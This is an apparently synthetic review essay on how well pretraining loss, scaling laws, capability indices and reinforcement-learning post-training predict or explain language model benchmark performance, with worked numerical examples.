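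In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) pretrained 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned them, and tried to predict which of two variants would do better after fine-tuning. Perplexity was misleading, and other indicators cut the error rate by more than half. The variants differed in training data and objectives, so the result does not isolate the effect of optimisation, but it shows that loss can be a poor way to choose between models of the same size, even if it tracks progress well over a large range of sizes.

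Fine-tuned scores can also be a poor measure of capability. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer et al., 2026) compared 27 models with 16 million parameters each, all but one trained by federated learning, in which separate groups keep their data and share only model updates. Perplexity ranged from 89 to 384, a difference of about 1.5 nats in loss, but scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, ranged only from 50.0 to 53.1 after full fine-tuning.

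Five models with random weights and no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning, so the tests could not detect whether a model of this size had been pretrained. The scores therefore don't show that loss fails to predict ability. When Großer and colleagues measured the pretrained models' perplexity on the GLUE text directly, it correlated with pretraining perplexity at 0.83.

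### A loss gap with no measurable gain

In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a lower loss brought no clear gain in downstream accuracy. They trained two 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 models on 50 billion tokens, one with AdamW throughout and the other with Muon for one group of weight matrices. The Muon model had the lower validation loss, 2.885 nats against 2.903, but its average accuracy on seven tasks was nearly the same, at 42.0% against 41.7%.

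A loss gap of 0.017 nats should produce only a small gain, about 0.4 percentage points at this loss on the invented error curve used earlier for Gadre and colleagues' formula. The standard errors on the individual tasks were between 0.5 and 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two averages is uncertain by roughly 0.7 points. The experiment therefore could not have detected the expected gain, and its null result is no evidence against the usual relationship.

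The difference on Lambada is harder to dismiss. The Muon model was less accurate (25.5% against 27.6%) and had a higher perplexity (68.5 against 63.3, a difference of 0.08 nats), even though its validation loss was lower. But each optimiser had only one training run, so this could still be an effect of the random seed.

### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested base models, while some of the studies that found differences tested fine-tuned ones. This fits the results on weight decay and overtraining, where the models' ranking changed after fine-tuning. It cannot explain the results from Nexus or the comparison of deep and wide models, because those models were tested without a separate fine-tuning stage.

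For Nexus, the size of the effect is a better explanation. If a token covers about four bytes, an improvement of 0.032 nats per token is about 0.012 bits per byte. A constant shift of that size would come to about 0.02 on the area measure that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used. That is as much as the effect of changing the architecture or optimiser settings, and a tenth of the effect of changing the data. They would therefore have counted an effect as large as that of Nexus as minor, so the two findings hardly conflict on base models.

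A small shift in task loss can still matter on a benchmark. The average gains from Nexus were 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points, not far below the 4.2-point range that the REGMIX experiments produced by changing the data mix. The comparison is rough because the models, tests and training budgets differed, but it suggests that "data matters ten times as much" holds for the shift in task loss and not necessarily for the scores users see.

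Noise is enough to explain much of the rest, including the missing gain in the Mamba-2 comparison and probably the swings in single benchmarks with Nexus. The deep and wide models differ by more than noise on some tests, but the learning rate could explain that difference as well as their shape could.

The weight decay results are the hardest to dismiss. The reversal appeared within one model family, with the same data and architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not have found it, because they tried no weight decay above 0.1 and did not fine-tune their models. The evidence covers supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 4 billion parameters. Han and colleagues caution that in very large models with long training runs, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning.

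## How do model families differ in capability for the same compute?

The experiments on data, architecture and optimisation mostly changed one thing at a time in fairly small models. Commercial model families differ in all of these at once, and developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to separate the causes. Outsiders can still collect the benchmark scores of public models, estimate the compute used to train each, and compare families at equal compute. These comparisons show large gaps, but much of a gap can come from how well each family's training prepared it for the tests.

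### Observational scaling laws

Researchers normally fit a scaling law by training a series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that already existed. Compute alone predicted scores poorly across developers, because some families get more ability out of the same compute. The method therefore inserts a step between compute and task scores:

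1. Collect each model's scores on standard benchmarks and reduce them to a few capability values with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The score of model m on benchmark i is then B ≈ γᵢ · S, where S is the model's list of capability values and γᵢ is a set of weights.
2. Within each family f, fit capability as a straight line in the logarithm of compute: S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f. Each family has its own slope θ_f and intercept ν_f.
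3. Convert capability into a score on a harder task: Y ≈ σ(β · S + α). Here σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and β and α are the same for every family.

The model family appears only in the second equation. If the third equation holds, two models with the same capability values get the same score on a new task, regardless of who trained them or how much compute their training took.

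Ruan and colleagues analysed benchmark scores from 77 base models in 21 families. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within families, a straight line in log compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component, even for families trained mainly on code or on many languages. This is limited evidence of a linear relationship, because most open families contain only three to five sizes and a line through so few points usually fits well.

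The forecasts are a harder test. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many models below the original limit already scored close to perfect. The capability values predicted the stronger models' scores well, and much better than compute did. The fitted curves, which the team published in May 2024, also remained accurate for 20 models collected by that September, including the largest Llama 3.1.

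They then studied agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. On two collections of these tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, they set aside the best tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted those models' results using only models that scored more than 10 percentage points lower. Scores on the programming test HumanEval contributed heavily to these predictions.

The same approach worked for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the capability values, then fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without this technique and another to scores with it. Data from weak models were enough to predict how much stronger models would gain. The gain from chain-of-thought grew markedly with capability. The additional gain from self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning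 (five here) and takes the most common answer, grew less.

These results support the third equation, which relates scores on some tests to scores on others. They give weaker support to forecasts from compute, because Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its own scores on simpler tests, which were available only after it had been trained.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also questions what the capability values measure. Size predicts scores so strongly that the main component becomes a proxy for the number of parameters, and principal component analysis ignores measurement error. Kearns fitted an alternative statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. Mixing size with ability matters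 most when interpreting a component as "reasoning", because the component can still give good forecasts as long as new models resemble the old ones.

### Turning a lead into a compute advantage

A family offset is easier to interpret when expressed as compute. Suppose capability rises by 1.0 for every tenfold increase in compute in both family A and family B, and B is 0.5 ahead at every level of compute. Matching a family B model with one from family A then takes 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute, whether the models are small or very large.

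If the slopes differ, no single multiplier describes the lead. In the next example, A still gains 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute, but B gains only 0.8.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Capability of A | Capability of B | Compute A needs to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 times as much |
| 10²³ | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 times as much |
| 10²⁴ | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 times as much |
| 10²⁵ | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.8 times as much |

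Family B is much more capable than family A among small models, but less capable among the largest. The size of B's advantage also depends on which family's compute is adjusted to close the gap. At 10²² FLOP, A needs 3.2 times as much compute to match B, but B could match A with 4.2 times less compute, because B loses capability more slowly as its compute shrinks.

Ruan and colleagues use the same conversion to put all their models on one scale. They take the combined capability P = β · S + α, fit P = w · log C + b to a reference family, and solve for the compute that this family would need to match a given model:

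log C_equivalent = (P − b) / w

They use Llama 2 as the reference family, so they can describe any model, even one whose training compute is secret, by the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match its performance. For models much stronger than the largest Llama 2, this figure is accurate only if the family's trend between compute and performance continues beyond the models Meta trained.

### Predicting a family from one small model

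Fitting a slope and an intercept for each family takes at least two models, and preferably several. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced this to one by assuming that all families share the same slopes. They model a family's level of skill k as

skill = a + β₁ · log s + β₂ · log t + β₃ · log s · log t

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. Only a, the intercept, varies between families. It absorbs everything else about a family, such as the quality of its data. A weighted sum of a few skills then determines each benchmark score through an S-shaped function.

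Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the model to 30 families and 12 benchmarks. For each family in turn, they used data from only its smallest member to predict the performance of the larger ones. The errors were often lower than those of methods based on total compute. With size and training tokens entered separately, the model also showed that "reasoning" (mathematics, science and logic puzzles) depended mostly on model size, while "knowledge" (common sense and basic facts) depended on both. Two models with the same compute can therefore have different strengths just because one is larger and the other was trained on more text.

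On some benchmarks, a version of *Sloth* with the same intercept for every family did about as well as one with separate intercepts, which suggests that family offsets are small there. But the method usually needs at least one tested model from each family, and its most accurate version may not work for models unlike those it was fitted to. *Sloth* also assumes that the families' lines are parallel, so it can't detect when a family's lead grows or shrinks with scale. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a later model that also allows for differences between families and adds uncertainty estimates to its predictions.

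### Do the offsets disappear at equal loss?

Some model families may be more capable at equal compute partly because they reach a lower loss. If that were the only reason, all families would fall on a single curve when capability is plotted against loss instead of compute. Huang and colleagues found something close to this when they fitted one straight line to 31 public models, with no separate terms for each family. Scores on most individual benchmarks also followed a line.

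To make the comparison fairer, Huang and colleagues gave every model at most 1,900 tokens of context, because a long context helps compression but not short test questions. They also used the newest text available, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it. The result suggests that a good part of the offset between families comes from differences in the loss they reach with the same compute. The study did not compare the models' compute, though, so it could not measure how much.

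Benchmark scores can also rise without better compression. When DeepSeek added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data, its scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU rose by more than 10 points, while its scores on TriviaQA, where the model must supply the answer itself, did not change. A family trained on such data will score higher on MMLU than its compression predicts, though its developer may have had good reasons for adding the questions.

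### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that differences in training on the test task explain most of the apparent gaps between model families. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about the tests in choosing the training data. For example, some developers put instructions and sample answers into the pretraining text, while others try several data mixes and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. These practices differ from contamination because neither requires test questions to be in the training data.

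They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the following equation to their accuracy:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the level of compute at which scores begin to rise, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ, which is the advantage of newer models at equal compute, was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

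The researchers then gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which had looked very different, now followed similar curves, even though every Pythia model had scored no better than chance before the extra training.

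Two further experiments tested the explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. The resulting gap was much like the one between new and old models, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed it. In the second, they changed the format of the tests. Newer models had no clear advantage on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag under the usual method, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers. They had a large advantage when the same questions listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. Scoring MMLU by the probabilities of the answers removed the newer models' lead.

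There is strong evidence that newer models did better on MMLU for their compute mainly because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they knew much more. The evidence for GSM8K is less clear. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems teach mathematics as well as a format, so fine-tuning every model on them equally may remove real differences in ability along with differences in preparation. The unadjusted score is more useful for judging what someone can do with the base model straight away, and the adjusted score is more useful for judging what they could do after a little fine-tuning.

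The adjustment also changed the models' ranking. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. The best accuracy available for a given amount of compute has improved since November 2023, but the adjustment shrank that improvement, measured as the area between two curves, to a sixth of its original size. Equal scores at equal compute may still understate the newer models' progress, because many of them are small and over-trained, which should have put them at a disadvantage in this comparison. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion at similar training compute, and it takes much less compute to run.

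In their work on observational scaling laws, Ruan and colleagues describe model families as differing in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues apply their own finding to this work, arguing that training on the test task is a very effective way to raise that efficiency, and possibly the main one. On this view, a family's intercept partly reflects which tests its developer had in mind, so it can change with the next release even if nothing else about the recipe does.

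### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Tracking offsets over several years requires a scale that lasts, and most benchmarks don't, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

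score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

In this equation, C_m is the model's capability, not compute. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit finds the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores, initially 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

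The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses this equation. Epoch AI now includes 41 benchmarks in the index and estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Benchmarks differ in how well they separate models. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

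The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so any relationship found between ECI and compute is not built into the index. The fit does assume that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering test and worse on one that requires understanding images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Training on the test task can also raise a model's ECI, because the index is built from public test scores.

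### How quickly the offsets change

On the original scale, before conversion to ECI points, Ho and colleagues related capability C_m to training compute F by C_m = k · log F + b. The slope k is the gain in capability per unit of log compute, and the intercept b measures how good a model's methods and data are. If the best models' intercepts rise by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). This is the same calculation as in the worked example, with a newer generation of models in place of family B.

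They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives exp(Δb/k) = exp(1.77), or about sixfold a year. The capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 a year in total, so roughly half of the improvement would have happened without any growth in compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated the slope, k, from three families of Llama models with four models each. It was 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two generations but 0.12 for Llama 3.1, so tenfold more compute raised capability by 0.41 and 0.46 in the older families and by only 0.28 in the newest. These slopes gave yearly progress estimates of about fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, respectively. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no firm reason to exclude it. With four models per family, it is hard to tell whether the slopes really differ, and if they do, a single yearly rate cannot be right at every scale.

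Other estimates range even more widely. Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates compares several of them, including one from a 2024 study by Ho and others.

| Method | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 statistical model | Language models from 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | about 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, capability index | Includes some gains from post-training | about 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
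| Trend in the least compute used to reach each capability level | Models from 2023 to 2025, includes some gains from post-training | 16-fold (median) to about 60-fold (weighted average) | 2- to 200-fold |

The compute needed to reach a given capability in the future depends heavily on how fast that requirement falls. If a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, in two years it will take about 10²⁴ if the requirement falls threefold a year, 3 × 10²³ if it falls sixfold, and 4 × 10²² if it falls sixteenfold.

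The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers pretraining up to 2023, before developers began to train models with RL to reason at length. The trend in the last row measures how quickly others catch up after one developer reaches a capability. Catching up can take much less compute than reaching the capability first, because a small model can learn from a stronger one's output. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Such calculations normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason.

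The data are also thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a trend may rest on two or three models, and a single inefficient one can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that trend continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. The 2024 study has a different weakness, since it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. According to one critic, the true rate could be as much as nine times lower than the study's estimate.

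*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new training methods experimentally. It estimates a decade of algorithmic progress at several thousandfold for models with 2023 levels of compute, but possibly only 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the gain at large scale came from replacing LSTMs, an older architecture, with transformers, whose loss falls faster as compute grows, so the change became more valuable as developers scaled up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that improvements that help equally at every scale came to only about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. The 2025 paper's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its figures for large models depend on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude.

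The newsletter attributes much of the remaining progress to better data. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that. The author's best guess is still tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. That range is a fair summary of the evidence. Offsets between generations of models clearly shift by a factor of several each year, but some of that shift comes from training on the test task, and nobody has yet measured how much.

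### What existing models cannot show

A developer or regulator usually wants to know what would happen if something changed, such as the amount of compute or the data mix. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change a on a training recipe ψ as

effect = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The effect of a change to a training recipe is the expected result y with the change minus the expected result of the same recipe without it. No developer trains a frontier model twice to measure this effect, so only one of the two results exists. A fit to public models replaces the missing result with one from another developer's model, which differs in many other ways.

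Release date often confounds comparisons between model families. Newer families have newer architectures, but they also have better data and more training aimed at benchmarks, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of the data to the architecture. Compute is also confounded with time, because the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while methods have improved. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), which estimates the effects of data mixes from public models, points out that larger models also tend to train on more text, so a regression can attribute some of the effect of one to the other without fitting the data any worse. The paper therefore treats its estimates as associations.

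Suppose developers with ten times the compute also prepare better data, and their models' capability is 1.0 higher, with 0.7 coming from compute and 0.3 from data. A fit of capability against compute then has a slope of 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute, and it predicts new models well as long as developers keep improving their data as they add compute. If one developer's compute falls tenfold while its data stay the same, the fit predicts a drop of 1.0, but the true drop is 0.7. The drop would be smaller still if the developer spent the savings on better data.

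Fitting within a single family avoids some of this, since the recipe stays roughly constant, but then the result applies only to that recipe. Controlled experiments on small models can establish causes, but König and colleagues note that they can't show whether the effect is the same at full scale, which only larger training runs can settle. Giving every model the same fine-tuning allows controlled experiments on large models too, because fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining and researchers can apply it to models they could never afford to train. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it to produce and remove a gap between groups of models, instead of inferring the gap's cause from a regression.

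## How does post-training raise capability without lowering pretraining loss?

Fine-tuning can greatly change a model family's benchmark scores without changing its published loss figures, because developers measure that loss on the base model, before post-training. The same is true of reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train base models to reason at length.

### Predicting text and solving problems

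Measuring the loss again after RL would not capture the gain either, because RL has a different objective. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to text that somebody else wrote. RL maximises

J = average of r(x, y)

where x is a problem, y is a response that the model itself writes, and r is the reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A proof can begin "Let n be even" or "Assume n is even" and reach the same result, so RL rewards both equally. But if held-out text uses one opening, a model that strongly prefers the other will have a high loss on those words. Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the things that models learn from RL, and none of these requires predicting web pages better.

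### One step of reinforcement learning

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to an open trillion-parameter base model. The following step uses their group size of 16 and an invented problem, finding the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, which is 2,500.

1. The model writes 16 attempts. It samples its tokens at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with 2,500 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The model never sees a worked solution.
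3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

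This is a crude way to assign credit, because the update also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct attempt. But over thousands of problems, useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, and the errors partly cancel. Tang and colleagues also rewarded the model for putting the answer in the required format, and they limited how much a single token could influence an update.

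RL needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, because if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81% if the base model solves the problem one time in ten, 15% if one time in a hundred, and under 2% if one time in a thousand.

### Longer reasoning at run time

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation per problem and a place to keep partial results. RL reinforces this when longer reasoning leads to more right answers. Tang and colleagues raised the length limit in stages from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during training, then taught the model to work at three lengths.

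| Setting | Average tokens per response | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

All three rows come from the same weights. Going from low to medium takes 3.4 times as many tokens and adds 22 points on AIME, while going from medium to high adds less than one point. When the team doubled the length limit for a smaller model, its responses became nearly twice as long but its rewards hardly rose. During training, models also wrote longer and longer responses to simple questions that they already answered correctly.

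A loss measurement misses all of this, because the model has to predict each token of a fixed text immediately and cannot reason first.

### Gains from a fixed base model

The first open demonstration was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made in early 2025 by applying RL to a base model without fine-tuning it first. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of RL, according to Epoch AI, and the RL used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. Tang and colleagues list scores of 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained on examples of reasoning. The pretraining loss is the same for all of these scores.

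Their own model kept improving after a first round of RL, which brought it to 84.2% on AIME 2026. The team then fine-tuned the original base model on the RL model's shortest correct solutions, which raised the score to 88.1%, and a second round of RL raised it to 92.5%. On IMOAnswerBench, a harder set of olympiad problems, the score rose from 59.3% after the first round to 72.7% after the second. The main results omit the base model's score, so they show only part of the gain. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scored higher on AIME 2026, at 96.4%, but it started from a different base model.

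Tang and colleagues also post-trained a 104-billion-parameter base model in two ways. It scored 65.3% on AIME 2026 after RL alone and 78.0% after fine-tuning on solutions from the trillion-parameter model. The scores differ by almost 13 points, although the base model and its pretraining loss were the same. The better result depends on distillation, so some of the capability came from the larger model's pretraining, which the smaller model's loss does not measure either.

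Competition mathematics is close to the best case for RL, since a program can check the answers. Gains on broader measures are harder to attribute to RL. Epoch AI found that since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. But base models were improving too, and a separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models appeared, though such turning points are hard to date exactly.

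Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, controlled statistically for the base model's perplexity. Among open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, ECI rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other pretraining data. This suggests that about half of recent progress in open models is not reflected in lower perplexity. Some of that half may come from changes in pretraining data rather than post-training, since those changes can also raise benchmark scores at a given loss.

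### Estimates from before reasoning models

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured gains of this kind before RL became so important. It expressed them as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques it surveyed, which included fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools, were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Applying them usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate models trained to reason at length.

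Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which small models score no better than chance. After fine-tuning on such a task, weaker models began to score above chance, and more fine-tuning data extended this to still weaker models. In some cases, this shift let them predict the behaviour of models trained with up to four times as much compute. A loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues found on exam questions therefore depends on how the model is used, and post-training can shift it.

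### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

A model that solves a problem only after RL may have learned something new, or it may have been able to solve the problem before but rarely did. Pachocki leans towards the view that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If that is right, pretraining loss could still indicate the limit of what post-training can reach, even though it is a poor guide to the finished system's capability.

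*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this view. It compared open models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RL. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with a large k it indicates whether the model can solve a problem at all. The RL models did better at k = 1, but the models they started from overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128.

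An invented pair of problems shows how accuracy can rise while pass@k falls:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model four times as accurate, but the model no longer finds a solution it used to find about once in 50 attempts.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one solution had a correct chain of reasoning. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because an answer has to pass a series of tests.

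Later work has found the same in other models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies that replaced a base model's tokens with the RL model's choices at a few uncertain points in a solution. This recovered most of the RL model's accuracy, which suggests that the base model could already carry out the rest of the solution.

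The first of three main replies accepts that pass@k falls but gives a different cause. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model already solves, which makes its answers less varied. During ordinary RL, the model began to solve some problems that it previously couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but stopped solving others, so the total could fall even as the model learned. When only the hardest problems contributed updates, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 more consistently than plain RL by giving the model a little help from a teacher on problems slightly too hard for it. This gives RL something to reinforce when all attempts would otherwise fail, although the help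 comes from outside the base model.

Another reply is that the result depends on when RL starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After supervised fine-tuning of the same checkpoint, RL only made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Tang and colleagues saw both effects in a single run, where pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising.

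The third comes from chess, where researchers can inspect every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, and in other positions it strengthened wrong moves. The correct moves still had some probability before RL, so a defender of Yue and colleagues could argue that the model was already able to produce them.

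The most careful analysis so far supports a modest role for new ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. It divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing more answers before the token limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times (minus the reverse).

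When responses were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of that was not new knowledge. On problems where RL had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and their starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when they could write up to 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, the gain was mainly in reliability. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up.

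These starting models had already learned to reason at length from stronger models, so RL may have had less to add than it would with a plain base model. The recipes were also mostly for models with up to 7 billion parameters. Still, on balance, the evidence indicates that current RL mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally, and can add some new ones, particularly early in training or with well-chosen problems.

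Whether post-training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable matters less for a capability forecast than the debate might suggest. Someone who asks for a program wants one that works, and often has no way to pick it out of 256 attempts. Errors also compound over the steps of a task, as they do over the tokens of an exact-match answer. If errors are independent, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes a 50-step task 0.5% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it 61% of the time. With 200 steps, the figures are less than one in a billion and 13%. No realistic number of attempts would let the less reliable model finish the longer task, so a change that looks like only a gain in reliability on short problems can amount to a new ability on long ones.

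### Which base models gain the most?

If RL builds on rare successes, its results should depend on how much probability the base model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this idea precise. They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the model. Cov_N is the share of responses whose probability under π̂ is at most 1/N of their probability under π. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it means fewer good responses are out of reach with about N attempts.

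Loss is an average and can hide differences in coverage. For example, suppose two hypothetical base models are tested on problems with one good answer each. Model A gives every good answer a probability of 1%, while model B gives half of them 10% and the other half 0.1%. Both models have the same average loss on the good answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer (nats) | 4.61 | 4.61 |
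| Solved in one attempt | 1% | 5% |
| Solved at least once in 16 attempts | 15% | 42% |
| Solved at least once in 500 attempts | 99% | 70% |

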